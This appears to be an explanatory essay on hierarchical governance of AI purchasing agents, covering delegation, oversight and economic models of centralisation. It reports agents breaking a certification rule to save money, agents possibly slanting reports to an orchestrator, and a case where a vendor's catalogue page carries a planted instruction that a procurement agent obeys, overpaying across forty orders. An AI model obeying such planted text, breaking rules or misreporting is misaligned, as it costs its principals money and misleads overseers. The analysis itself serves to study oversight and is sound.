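# Hierarchical governance of autonomous AI agents: local autonomy and central alignment, from the work unit to the state

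## What is governed, at which levels, and why the levels conflict

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. A program that reads stock records, compares quotes, places an order and checks whether the goods arrived is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only suggests a supplier. Organisations now run several agents at a time, sometimes under an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Hierarchical governance assigns authority over these agents by setting what an agent may decide alone, what it must pass to an orchestrator or a person, and which rules of the company, the model's developer or the state bind the levels below them.

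Verbs such as "plan" and "decide" are hard to avoid here. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses them, without implying human-like intent, for outputs that would count as planning or deciding if a person produced them.

### A company that buys through agents

For example, a manufacturer might have plants in four regions: North, South, East and West. Each region has a purchasing agent that orders cartons, toner and spare parts. A purchasing orchestrator sets the four budgets and collects the orders. It answers to the head of purchasing, a human manager who works under company policy. The agents run on a model that an outside developer trained and rents out under its own rules. National law covers every order.

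A principal is the person, organisation or agent on whose behalf another agent acts. A regional agent has at least two principals, the orchestrator it acts for directly and the company behind the orchestrator. If each regional agent may place orders of up to €10,000, it holds the decision right for those orders, meaning the recognised authority to settle them without asking anyone. It must escalate larger orders, or pass them up a level.

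Parts of this arrangement already exist. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum for small contracts across thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use similar vendors. In the supermarket system that *Flowr* (2026) describes, a procurement agent drafts orders and a human approves them. The full chain in the example is not yet common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found few agents designed to coordinate outside programming, and no company that had deliberately connected agents across several business functions.

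### Who can decide, see and act

Seven levels bear on an order for cartons. The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Level | What it can decide | What it can observe | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional purchasing agent | Supplier, quantity and timing, within its limits | Stock, quotes and deliveries in its own region | Seconds to minutes |
| Purchasing orchestrator | Budgets and the division of work among agents | The agents' reports and the shared order records | Minutes |
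| Head of purchasing | Exceptions, large orders, stopping an agent | Summaries, alerts and escalated orders | Hours to days |
| Company | Supplier policy, overall limits, choice of model | Accounts and audits across all regions | Weeks to months |
| Model developer | What the model will refuse, and the terms of use | Requests to its model, with little business context | Minutes for a filter, months for a new model |
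| National legislature and regulators | What is lawful, and the penalties | Filings, inspections and complaints | Months to years |
| International body | Standards and treaties that states or firms may adopt | What its members report | Years |

An international body usually acts through the levels below it. For example, the International Organization for Standardization publishes the environmental management standard ISO 14001, which binds the East agent only once a state or the company requires certified suppliers.

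The model developer fits less neatly into these levels. It is formally one of the company's suppliers, but its training limits what the agents will do, whoever instructs them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of all turns in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted under about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. These figures come from software work, so they are weak evidence about purchasing. The paper's finding on visibility is more relevant to purchasing, because Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session when customers built their own agents on its models. A developer in that position might see a request to buy cartons without knowing that it was the fortieth that month.

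*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer that lets a procurement agent reorder consumables at up to 50,000 rupees an order. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. If every order were at the cap, the total would be 2 million rupees, including about 330,000 in overpayment. The cap limits the loss on each order but not the total loss. If the orders were evenly spaced, a daily review would have caught the fault after two or three of them, but it would have taken about twenty times the reviewing effort.

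Speed and detail mostly fall, and breadth of view grows, from the regional agent in the table's first row to the international body in its last. Only the East agent knows that its usual carton supplier has just doubled its delivery time, while the total that the four regions owe to one firm can be seen only in the accounts. It would be much easier to settle who should decide if either level had all the knowledge.

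### Local autonomy against global alignment

Local autonomy is the set of decisions that an agent or unit may take without approval from above. It depends on permission as well as skill. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades it from A1 to A5 by the accountability an organisation will accept. At A1, a person calls the agent for a single task and corrects it directly. From A3 upwards, control shifts from supervision during the work to rules set beforehand, and then to delegated authority. The paper predicts that most applications will stay between A1 and A3, because errors are harder to contain and reverse at higher grades.

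Global alignment is the degree to which the combined actions of all units serve the goals and stay within the limits set for the whole. Four agents in a company can each do as they are told and still produce a poor result together.

Suppose first that the company favours alignment. Its policy requires ISO 14001 certificates from suppliers for every purchase above €1,000. In three regions, several certified firms sell cartons, so the rule is easy to follow. East has only one, which takes eight days to deliver. On Tuesday the East agent finds that cartons will run out on Friday, and an uncertified local firm could deliver on Thursday. If the agent follows the rule, the packing line stops. Whoever wrote the policy had sound reasons but relied on information from the other regions. The company could let agents waive the rule in an emergency, but then each agent would decide what counts as an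 emergency while under pressure to buy cheaply. If national law requires the certificate, nobody in the company holds the decision right to waive it.

Now suppose that the company favours autonomy. It wants to spend no more than €1 million a year with any one supplier, because the failure of a supplier it relied on more heavily would stop every plant. Headquarters sets a cap of €300,000 per supplier in each region and leaves the rest to the agents. The same supplier quotes lowest in all four regions, and each agent spends €280,000 with it. Every agent stays within its regional cap, but the company spends €1.12 million with that supplier, which is €120,000 over its limit.

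A cap of €250,000 would make the breach impossible, but if West needed €400,000 of a part that only this firm makes, it would fall short while North's allowance sat unused. The orchestrator could instead keep a running total and allocate what remains as requests come in. That would restore the flexibility, but every large order would have to wait for one agent, whose record would have to be right.

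de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, prove a related result for bank lending. In their model, a lending agent estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and marks it down for uncertainty:

score = μ − λs + ε

Here μ is the estimate, s is the uncertainty of the data on the applicant's group, λ (above zero) is the agent's aversion to uncertainty, and ε is random noise. The agent approves any score at or above a threshold τ. Two groups have the same true creditworthiness, but one has thinner credit files and so a larger s. The local monitor checks that equal scores receive equal decisions, and every decision passes. But the thin-file group's scores are lower by λ times the difference in s, so fewer of its members reach the threshold, and the gap in approval rates can exceed the bank's limit.

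The proof is sound but modest, as the paper stresses. A single lending agent would produce the gap, so the result shows that a consistency check does not secure fair outcomes, not that interaction among agents creates harm. The supplier limit is a stronger reason for concern about teams, because no region breaches anything alone. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list six ways in which local compliance can fail to add up, and several apply to the purchasing company. Agents may all react to a common signal, as the four do to one low quote. Valid permissions may also combine into an action that nobody authorised. If one agent may register new suppliers and another may pay registered suppliers, together they can pay a firm that does not exist. There may also be no one accountable for the joint result.

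### Two ways of drawing the levels

The seven levels above are based on authority. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over 200 publications, bases its levels on values instead. The macro level holds ethics meant to apply everywhere, such as fairness and privacy. The meso level holds the values of nations, industries and cultures, and the micro level holds those of an organisation and its tasks. Values at higher levels constrain those at lower ones. The scheme leaves out individual people's values. The more specialised an agent is, the more levels it must satisfy. A general-purpose model can be aligned with macro-level values alone, while an agent built for one company's purchasing must satisfy all three levels. This roughly divides the work of alignment between the developer, who sells to everyone, and the company.

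Zeng and colleagues distinguish conflicts between levels, such as a national demand for transparency against a firm's wish for confidentiality, from differences within one level, as when two countries set different rules for the same product. Ranking the levels helps with conflicts between them, but it can't settle a conflict between a country's law and an industry's custom, since both are at the meso level. The survey also describes human values as elastic and dependent on context, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a stricter ranking for software, close to what developers call an instruction hierarchy. Global rules bind every agent, and the rules for a workflow or a single agent may add to them but never override them. Under this design, if the certificate rule were global, the East agent could not waive it, whatever it knew about Friday.

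Reid and colleagues instead ask what minimum shared governance binds any two interacting agents. In a singular setting, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In a federated setting, several organisations share agreed rules, and each controls only its own agents. In an open setting, no common authority exists, and an agent must verify an unfamiliar agent's claims or go without trust. Common rules can still arise there through polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority overlap and none controls all the others.

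The four regional agents form a singular setting. The setting becomes federated if a supplier responds with its own agent under a standing contract, and open if the West agent searches the web for unknown sellers. The company may not notice the change, because a supplier can have an agent answer emails that a clerk used to handle. Common ownership doesn't always make a setting singular, either. Reid and colleagues count any unit of governing authority as an organisation, even a division or a team, so four regional subsidiaries with their own budgets and rival interests may be federated in practice.

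The first scheme helps identify whose values an order conflicts with, and the second helps identify who could have stopped it. Neither gives the model developer its own level. Zeng and colleagues have no tier for it, and Reid and colleagues treat a company and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent. This hides a source of conflict for the purchasing company, because the developer may retrain or retire the model that all four agents use on its own schedule.

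### Four measures of success

Task performance means getting the right goods on time and at a good price. Compliance with higher rules means staying within the limits set by the company, the developer and the law, including limits on totals. Containment of errors concerns how far a mistake spreads, and how much it costs, before something stops it. The burden of oversight includes staff time, delay and the computing used for checks.

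The first two can conflict in a single purchase. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave simulated purchasing agents a list on which the cheapest toner cost $2,800 and arrived in two days, while the cheapest from a certified supplier cost $5,200 and took seven. An agent that ignores the rule requiring a certified supplier saves $2,400 and gets the toner five days sooner.

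Containment also depends on structure. A central orchestrator is well placed to enforce the €1 million limit, but an error in its supplier list reaches all four regions at once. Separate regional agents confine such an error to one region, provided that they differ. Reid and colleagues warn that if all four are copies of one specification, one flaw repeats across the whole population, so separating them protects much less than it appears to.

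More oversight does not reliably increase containment either. Suppose the head of purchasing must approve every order, each agent places 60 a day, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking then takes three hours a day per agent, or twelve hours in total. Either the company hires more reviewers or the checks get shorter, and Reid and colleagues describe how repeated requests reduce scrutiny until reviewers approve by reflex. The company then pays for reviews that provide little oversight. Raising the approval threshold leaves more time for large orders but lets more small errors through, as in the forty-order case. A formula alone cannot combine the four measures into one score, because someone has to decide how much saved money would offset a breach of the law.

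### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic models can show that a trade-off follows from stated assumptions, such as that only the region knows its suppliers, but not how large the trade-off is for a particular agent. Studies of human organisations draw on real stakes and long records, but the comparison with agents is loose because the threat of dismissal restrains employees but not agents, and employees are not copies of one another. Controlled experiments on agent teams can vary the structure while keeping the model and the task fixed, which supports causal claims, at least for those tasks. Tests of rule-following, such as the one by Okamoto and colleagues, can isolate the pressure that leads an agent to break a rule, though they involve no real money. Simulated societies show what can emerge over many rounds under rules the designer chose.

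Deployment reports have a realism that the other sources lack, but the parties that write them see only part of what happens. Anthropic could analyse only traffic to its own models, used Claude to classify it, and could not observe human review that took place later in a customer's system. Incident reports overrepresent spectacular failures, since companies seldom publish the small ones they catch themselves. Laws and official frameworks establish who holds authority on paper, but only tests and deployment records can show whether an agent in the East region follows them on a Friday with no cartons.

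## Economic models of who should decide

Economists studied scattered knowledge in firms long before software agents existed. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) presents the model closest to the purchasing company. In it, a firm has two divisions, and each manager knows only their own division's conditions. The firm can let the managers talk to each other and then decide separately, or have both report to a headquarters that decides for them.

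### Fitting local conditions against fitting together

Suppose that the North and South plants each choose a carton size. Let d₁ and d₂ be the chosen sizes, in steps above or below the company's standard carton, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the sizes that would suit each plant's products best. North's loss is

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

The first term is the cost of poor fit, such as half-empty boxes. The second is the cost of poor coordination, since two sizes forgo a bulk discount and stack badly on shared pallets. The number δ sets how much coordination matters relative to fit. South has the same loss with the plants swapped, so the company bears the mismatch twice:

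total loss = (d₁ − θ₁)² + (d₂ − θ₂)² + 2δ(d₁ − d₂)²

Now let θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = −1 and δ = 1, and assume that whoever decides knows all of this.

| Arrangement | d₁ | d₂ | Loss from poor fit | Loss from mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant ignores the other | 1 | −1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| One uniform size | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Selfish plants that allow for each other | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
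| A fully informed centre | 1/5 | −1/5 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.6 |

In the third row, each plant minimises only its own loss, so it picks the size halfway between its ideal and the other plant's choice. If South picks −1, North picks 0. South's best reply to 0 is −1/2, North's best reply to that is 1/4, and the replies converge to 1/3 for North and −1/3 for South. These sizes are further apart than the centre would choose because neither plant counts the loss that the mismatch causes the other.

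Nearly all of the improvement on 8 comes from the plants taking account of each other. The centre then saves another 0.18. The uniform rule does worse than the selfish plants here, but it improves as coordination gains weight. At δ = 1 it costs 25 per cent more than the ideal, but at δ = 9 it costs less than 3 per cent more, which a company might accept for the sake of simplicity.

### When headquarters depends on reports

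The fourth row assumes that the centre knows what both plants need. In the full model, headquarters observes neither θ₁ nor θ₂ and has to ask the division managers. Their reports are what economists call cheap talk: they cost nothing to send and nobody can verify them. Each manager puts a weight λ on his own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's. At λ = 1/2 he cares about both equally, and at λ = 1 he cares only about his own. Headquarters cares about the sum of the two profits.

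Suppose North's manager is wholly selfish, with θ₁ = 1 and δ = 1, and expects South's ideal size to be 0 on average. If he reports 1 and headquarters believes him, it sets North's carton at 0.6 and South's at 0.4, and North loses 0.20. If he could make headquarters believe 1.5, it would set the cartons at 0.9 and 0.6, and North would lose only 0.10. He therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and headquarters, knowing this, discounts his reports. Precise claims stop being credible, and in equilibrium a report conveys only a range. The ranges are narrow near the ordinary case and widen as the claimed need grows more unusual, so headquarters learns least about the plants that differ most from the average.

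Managers also exaggerate to each other. North gains if South moves towards North's size, and with the same numbers he would like South to believe 3. Either manager has less reason to exaggerate to headquarters, because it cares about both divisions. Whenever the managers are biased, their reports to headquarters therefore carry more information than their reports to each other.

A greater need for coordination narrows that advantage from both sides. As δ rises, headquarters enforces more of a compromise and responds less to each report, so exaggeration pays better. Peers respond more to each other as δ rises, because a mismatch would now cost them more, and each has less need to overstate his case. Alonso and colleagues measure the incentive by b, the fraction by which a manager would like to overstate his conditions:

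to headquarters: b = (2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ)

to a peer: b = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / (λ(1 − λ) + δ)

A report leaves b/(3 + 4b) of the variance in local conditions unexplained. The table applies the paper's formulas to five cases. Losses are expected totals per unit of variance in local conditions.

| Bias λ | Need for coordination δ | Information lost, to headquarters | Information lost, between peers | Loss if headquarters decides | Loss if managers decide | Loss with full information |
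|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3% | 23% | 0.166 | 0.158 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 18% | 0.460 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 9 | 14% | 15% | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.486 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4% | 6% | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 0.5122 | 0.5121 | 0.486 |

Decentralisation performs better than centralisation at any level of local bias if the need for coordination is small enough, and at any need for coordination if local bias, λ, is below 17/28 (about 0.61). Centralisation performs better only when local bias is strong and the need for coordination is high. This contradicts the common intuition that a firm needs a headquarters to coordinate parts that must work together.

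In the last row, local decisions do better by only about one part in 5,000, which no company would notice. The model therefore supports only the modest conclusion that a high need for coordination is a poor argument for central control unless the units are also strongly biased. The paper describes its supporting evidence from companies as informal, though experimenters have since tested the model on people in laboratories.

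The result also depends on timing. The managers in the main model decide simultaneously, but one purchasing agent will usually sign a contract before the others. An early mover can choose close to its own ideal and leave the rest to adjust. Alonso and colleagues show that with a first mover, centralisation performs better at any level of bias once coordination matters enough, though local decision-making still performs better at any given δ if the bias is small enough.

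### Delegating to a biased expert

The choice is simpler when there is a single agent and nothing to coordinate. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares a principal who delegates a decision to the agent with one who asks the agent for a report and then decides. Delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

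Suppose headquarters knows only that East needs between 400 and 1,000 cartons, with every number equally likely. The East agent knows the exact number but would always order 50 too many, because its instructions penalise shortages and ignore storage costs. Let the harm be the square of the error. The harm is then 2,500 if the agent decides, compared with an average of 30,000 if headquarters decides alone and orders 700.

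If headquarters asks the agent before deciding, the agent can credibly convey at most whether the need is below or above 600. Headquarters then orders 500 or 800, and the harm averages 10,000. The cutoff is 600 because an agent that needs exactly 600 would like 650, which is midway between the two orders, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Consultation here causes four times as much harm on average as delegation, even though the agent is biased and headquarters is not.

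If the agent ordered 150 too many, no report from it would be credible, but delegation would still be the better choice, with a harm of 22,500. At 200 too many, the harm would be 40,000, and headquarters would do better to order 700 and ignore the agent. If headquarters were better informed, it would do better to ignore the agent at a smaller excess. Delegating with a ceiling on orders is better than full delegation. For example, a ceiling of 950 cartons reduces the first agent's harm from 2,500 to about 2,220.

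Human approval is a different kind of limit, and economists disagree about its value. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One plausible reason is that an agent facing a veto proposes only what will pass, so the principal learns less from its proposals. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, shows that this finding fails in another reasonable model of the veto. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, find that when the only choice is whether to accept or reject a project, taking an informed agent's advice is equivalent to delegating, provided that the bias is small and the principal has no information of her own. By that result, if the head of purchasing knows nothing about an order except what a slightly biased agent has told her,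 her approval adds delay without improving the decision. Her approval is worth the delay when she knows something that the agent does not, such as a dispute with the supplier.

A principal can also keep one decision and hand over a related one. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that sharing control can benefit the principal when the two activities are complementary, because the agent then communicates better about the one the principal keeps. When the activities are substitutes, sharing control worsens communication and never benefits the principal. Headquarters might let East choose its carton supplier while setting the packing schedule itself, since each choice is worth more when it suits the other. The argument would not support splitting a choice between two interchangeable suppliers.

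### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Real authority depends on who has the relevant information. A superior who has not studied a proposal often does best to accept the recommendation of a subordinate who has, if their interests overlap enough. For example, if the head of purchasing signs every order but can investigate only one in five, the agents effectively decide the other four.

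Aghion and Tirole argue that giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. They list overload, urgency, lenient rules and having several superiors among the factors that affect how much real authority subordinates hold. Overload and urgency are both high in the purchasing company, where four agents can each send 60 orders a day to one person. But giving software more authority does less to encourage initiative. A human buyer may stop looking for better suppliers if the boss keeps overruling him, while an agent searches as much as its instructions and computing budget allow.

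An agent also gains real authority by drafting the options. Suppose the orchestrator presents three carton suppliers out of forty. The head of purchasing can pick any of the three, but not a supplier she has never heard of. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still give final approval. The company that trained the model then holds some of that authority too. Park calls this stacked delegation. The buying company delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set and no prompt can change.

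The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that a model can realistically produce once its vendor has trained it. Park describes it as a budget κ for departing from the model's usual answers. If a model picks one of two options with probability p under neutral wording, then making the other option its majority choice requires

κ ≥ ½ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))]

The threshold rises from 0.51 at p = 0.90 to 1.61 at p = 0.99, so a strong default is much harder to overturn than a moderate one.

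To see how often pressure could overturn a default, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and one that favoured profit or efficiency. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must choose whether to halt production or to continue and monitor. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times under neutral wording and 50 times under each of three added pressures, from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Where most of a model's answers under neutral wording were cautious, Park counted how often pressure reversed the majority. This happened in 20 of 30 cases for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before post-training, the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and in 5 of 57 afterwards. It happened in 15 of 60 cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 1 of 60 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

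The vendors' models differed most in dilemmas about harm to third parties, where pressure reversed GPT's answer in 78 per cent of cases and Claude's in 11 per cent. In a second test, the two Llama versions ranked stakeholders. Post-training cut the share of answers that put shareholders first from 69 to 28 per cent and raised the share that put customers first from 8 to 42 per cent. A company therefore also chooses some priorities when it chooses a model, perhaps without knowing it.

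Park tested small models from 2024 and 2025 and gave them both options ready-made. The experiment supports the claim about the vendor's influence on recommendations, but the claim about drafting the menu of options rests on argument. Rigidity is also not always a fault. The added pressure contained no new facts about the contamination, and a food company might be glad of an adviser that isn't swayed by talk of bankruptcy. Rigidity would be more worrying if good local evidence also failed to change the recommendation, which Park did not test.

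### Delegating everything, or one kind of decision

A company rarely knows exactly how an agent is biased. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) departs from the older models by making the principal unsure of the agent's beliefs and values. She weighs the agent's accuracy, its alignment with her own values, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options that become available to it.

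They prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she would agree with the agent's ranking of any two options after learning exactly what it believed and valued. The proof needs some technical assumptions, but the reason is simple. If she would side against the agent on even one pair of options, the possible decisions include a choice built around that pair, and she would do better not to delegate that choice, however good the agent is on other questions.

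Restricting the class of decisions removes most of the difficulty. For example, suppose a bet costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The principal puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent, and the agent will estimate it at either 60 or 40 per cent. She knows that the agent's estimates are far too cautious, because it always rains when the agent estimates 60 per cent and never rains when it estimates 40. At a price between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent buys exactly the winning bets. At any other price, it does what she would have done without its estimate. She therefore never does worse by delegating these bets than by deciding alone, although at a price of 0.9 the agent refuses even winning bets, which she would take if she knew its estimate.

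Better information does not always outweigh bad values, even within a narrow class. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice gains 2 on average by always opening it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing, but he either overvalues every outcome by 4 or undervalues every outcome by 3. Over the twelve equally likely cases in the paper's appendix, his choices would earn Alice about 1.92 on average, so she should not delegate. The paper's printed score omits two of Bob's gains, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The actual gap is small enough that Alice should delegate if Bob were slightly better informed or less biased.

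An agent's wider reach can make delegation more or less worthwhile. In a third example, Alice can open three boxes, which are worth 0.67 on average if she skips the bad one. Bob shares her values and beliefs but can also open two other boxes, which raise the average to 1.9. She would gain by delegating even if he charged a fee of 1. A purchasing agent that can compare thousands of suppliers has a similar advantage over a clerk with a telephone, but it may also encounter fraudulent sellers that the clerk would never have found.

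The theorem implies that the purchasing company does better with a written list of delegated decisions, such as reorders of cartons below €10,000, than with a general judgement that an agent is trustworthy. The list also has to limit series and combinations of orders, as the forty orders in the catalogue case showed.

### Do AI agents fit the models?

The models assume that each unit has a stable interest of its own. Human managers have one partly because firms reward them for their own division's results to motivate them. Alonso and colleagues note that a firm free to set λ, the weight managers put on their own division's profit, would choose 1/2, and that it would then not matter who decided. General Motors moved in that direction with a bonus plan that rewarded managers for the corporation's profit as well as their division's.

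Companies do not have to reward software for effort, so they have less reason to build in local bias. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, contrast economists, who usually take an agent's goals as given and design incentives around them, with the builders of an AI system, who have to supply the goals. Korinek and Balwit add that the difference is smaller than it looks, because programmers also have to work around features they cannot change. Supplying goals can fail if the principal misjudges what she wants, if she conveys it badly, or if the agent turns a correctly conveyed goal into the wrong actions.

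An order to keep the East plant supplied at the lowest cost gives the East agent a λ close to 1, even if nobody intended it. Rewriting the order to cover the whole company's costs should lower λ. The vendor's training will also have added priorities, and the resulting mixture may not be stable. Herrmann and colleagues assume consistent preferences and concede that systems built on neural networks may not have them. They argue that universal delegation can only be harder with such systems. This is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. An agent that argued for East's interests on Monday and stopped on Tuesday would have no fixed λ for the company to design around.

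The assumption that agents report strategically is more doubtful. Agents could come to exaggerate without planning to mislead, for example if developers kept adjusting prompts based on how many requests the orchestrator granted, and urgent wording got more requests granted. The economic models cannot show whether deployed agents behave this way. If the agents' reports are inaccurate but not slanted, a greater need for coordination no longer makes the reports to headquarters worse, and the model's most surprising result no longer holds.

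Imperfect reports are enough to favour local autonomy, even among agents that share the company's goals. Suppose that λ = 1/2, δ = 1 and every report loses a tenth of the information, whoever receives it. The same formulas then give a loss of 0.46 if headquarters decides and 0.43 if the units do, because each unit at least knows its own conditions exactly.

Logs could make the reports nearly perfect, because a company can record every quote an agent fetches and every page it reads. Human buyers leave no such record. With no information lost and δ = 1, headquarters would reach the ideal loss of 0.40, while wholly selfish units would lose 0.44. Good logs therefore strengthen the case for central control only if the agents are biased.

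Logs close only part of the information gap. They show which suppliers the East agent checked, but not the one it missed. An agent's written explanation for an order is another report by the agent, so the record of its searches and payments is better evidence. Someone also has to read the logs of 240 orders a day before the orders go out, and an orchestrator that summarizes them can leave out an important detail. The gap stays wide outside the company, because a supplier has no reason to share its own agent's logs.

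In the model, headquarters can commit only to who decides, and this may be the assumption that fits software worst. If headquarters could also commit in advance to how it would respond to every report, it could reward honesty or copy the decisions the units would have made. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that in models with such commitment, centralisation is always at least as good as decentralisation. Human bosses find it hard to bind themselves in this way, but a company can write an allocation rule into a program and leave it unchanged. An orchestrator built on a language model is harder to bind because it interprets each request afresh. By this argument, a plain program that divides the budget by a published formula may be a better centre than a more capable orchestrator that agents can persuade to change its decisions.

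### Wholes and parts that are both agents

In the 2008 model, headquarters cares only about the divisions' total profit. The result would still hold if headquarters somewhat favoured one division, but the model does not cover a headquarters that wants something neither division wants, such as more power over both. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit (2024) argues that no good mathematical theory yet describes agents made up of other agents, like a corporation and its departments or a state and its citizens. He considers this a critical gap in AI alignment research.

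Kulveit sets three requirements for such a theory. It should describe every level with the same kind of mathematical object. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract is not an agent. The theory should also be able to express real situations, including conflict between layers and cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. Finally, it should represent goals and beliefs as well as actions. Game theory usually treats players and coalitions as different kinds of thing. Kulveit sees more promise in active inference, a neuroscience theory that describes both perception and action as updating beliefs.

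Kulveit has no settled test for when a group counts as an agent. His working test is whether treating the group as an agent, with goals and beliefs, helps to predict what it does. By that standard, a corporation usually qualifies and a crowd in a shopping centre does not. The group need not be a stronger agent than its members. His example is a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but not much.

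One commenter on the post asked whether the alignment of the agents at the top is still the important question. That question is too narrow for the purchasing company, where four agents each followed their instructions and still broke the supplier limit. A stronger objection is that economics and politics get by with separate tools for separate parts of a system, and a single formal theory may be neither available nor necessary.

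A later reviewer of Kulveit's post was not fully convinced by the hierarchical framing but sketched a toy model of one part of the problem. In this model, an agent counts as having intent if some set of beliefs and goals would make its choice the single best one. Two agents that each flip a coin can both pass this test if each believes that the other's move depends on its own, but the pair considered as one agent fails it, so intent in the parts does not guarantee intent in the whole. The model does not yet cover the case where the parts and the whole both have intent but want different things, which is the conflict Kulveit wants a theory to explain.

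## Models of how many layers a hierarchy should have

The models above have at most one layer of agents below the principal, but the purchasing company has more. A spending rule passes from company policy through the head of purchasing, the orchestrator and a regional agent, and perhaps on to a helper agent that collects quotes. Each layer can catch a mistake, but it can also delay or distort what passes through it. Economists have mostly modelled these effects one at a time.

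### Control loss

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) defines control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. Control loss is the part lost as instructions and reports pass through layers. If each handover preserves the same fraction, *k* handovers preserve *a*ᵏ. The chain above has four handovers, so if *a* = 0.9, the helper agent carries out 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of what the company intended.

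Williamson drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed stories and drawings along a chain, each reproducing the previous person's version. After eighteen copies, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat. Limited attention causes further loss of information, because an executive who takes on more units has to accept less detail about each. These two causes would produce control loss even if nobody had a conflict of interest or a reason to exaggerate.

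The loss limits how large a firm can profitably grow. Suppose that every manager oversees ten people and that a worker who did exactly what the top intended would earn the firm 2, before pay. Pay costs 1.2 per worker, including a share of the managers' salaries. Profit per worker is then 2aᵏ − 1.2. At a = 0.9, profit is positive with four handovers, in a firm of 10,000 workers, but a fifth would make it negative. At a = 0.8, the firm is profitable only up to two handovers, or 100 workers.

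A firm can reduce the number of handovers by widening the span of control, the number of subordinates each manager oversees. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, give the example of a firm with 100 workers, which needs two handovers if each manager oversees ten people and three if each oversees five. With a = 0.9, two handovers preserve 81 per cent of the intent. Managers with five subordinates can spend more time on each, but three handovers would preserve as much intent only if a rose above 0.932.

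The same paper uses a simulation to argue that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable because its head loses the information needed to diagnose problems. This claim is a conjecture about one equation for how communication varies over time. The simulation gives the same result for organisations without a hierarchy, so the result is no reason to remove layers.

Software both raises and lowers *a*. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn divide each handover into formulating a message, sending it, receiving it and remembering it. Computers send and store text almost perfectly. A company can also give every agent the original policy along with the orchestrator's instructions, an option Bartlett's participants never had. Some economists objected to Williamson that good monitoring could correct errors along the way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy cannot be more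 faithful than its original, but this reply is much weaker when the agent at the bottom can read the original. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated organisations of three to eleven levels to compare similar remedies for people: dual hierarchies, mentoring and stronger ties between superiors and subordinates.

AI agents are still weak at formulating and interpreting instructions. An orchestrator that shortens a policy might change "certified under ISO 14001" to "approved". A regional agent might then guess what "approved" means, where a human buyer would have phoned to ask. An agent may also lose track of an instruction during a long task.

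The formula may fit agents badly. It assumes that each handover loses the same share of what is left. Copies of one model probably tend to drop the same kinds of detail, so whatever survives the first summary may survive the next three almost intact. In that case, aᵏ overstates the loss in long chains. The formula also counts every part of an instruction equally, although losing the €1 million supplier limit would matter far more than losing a preference for morning deliveries. The 0.9 is only illustrative, and a realistic figure would have to come from experiments measuring how errors spread through agent teams.

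### Approval in series and in parallel

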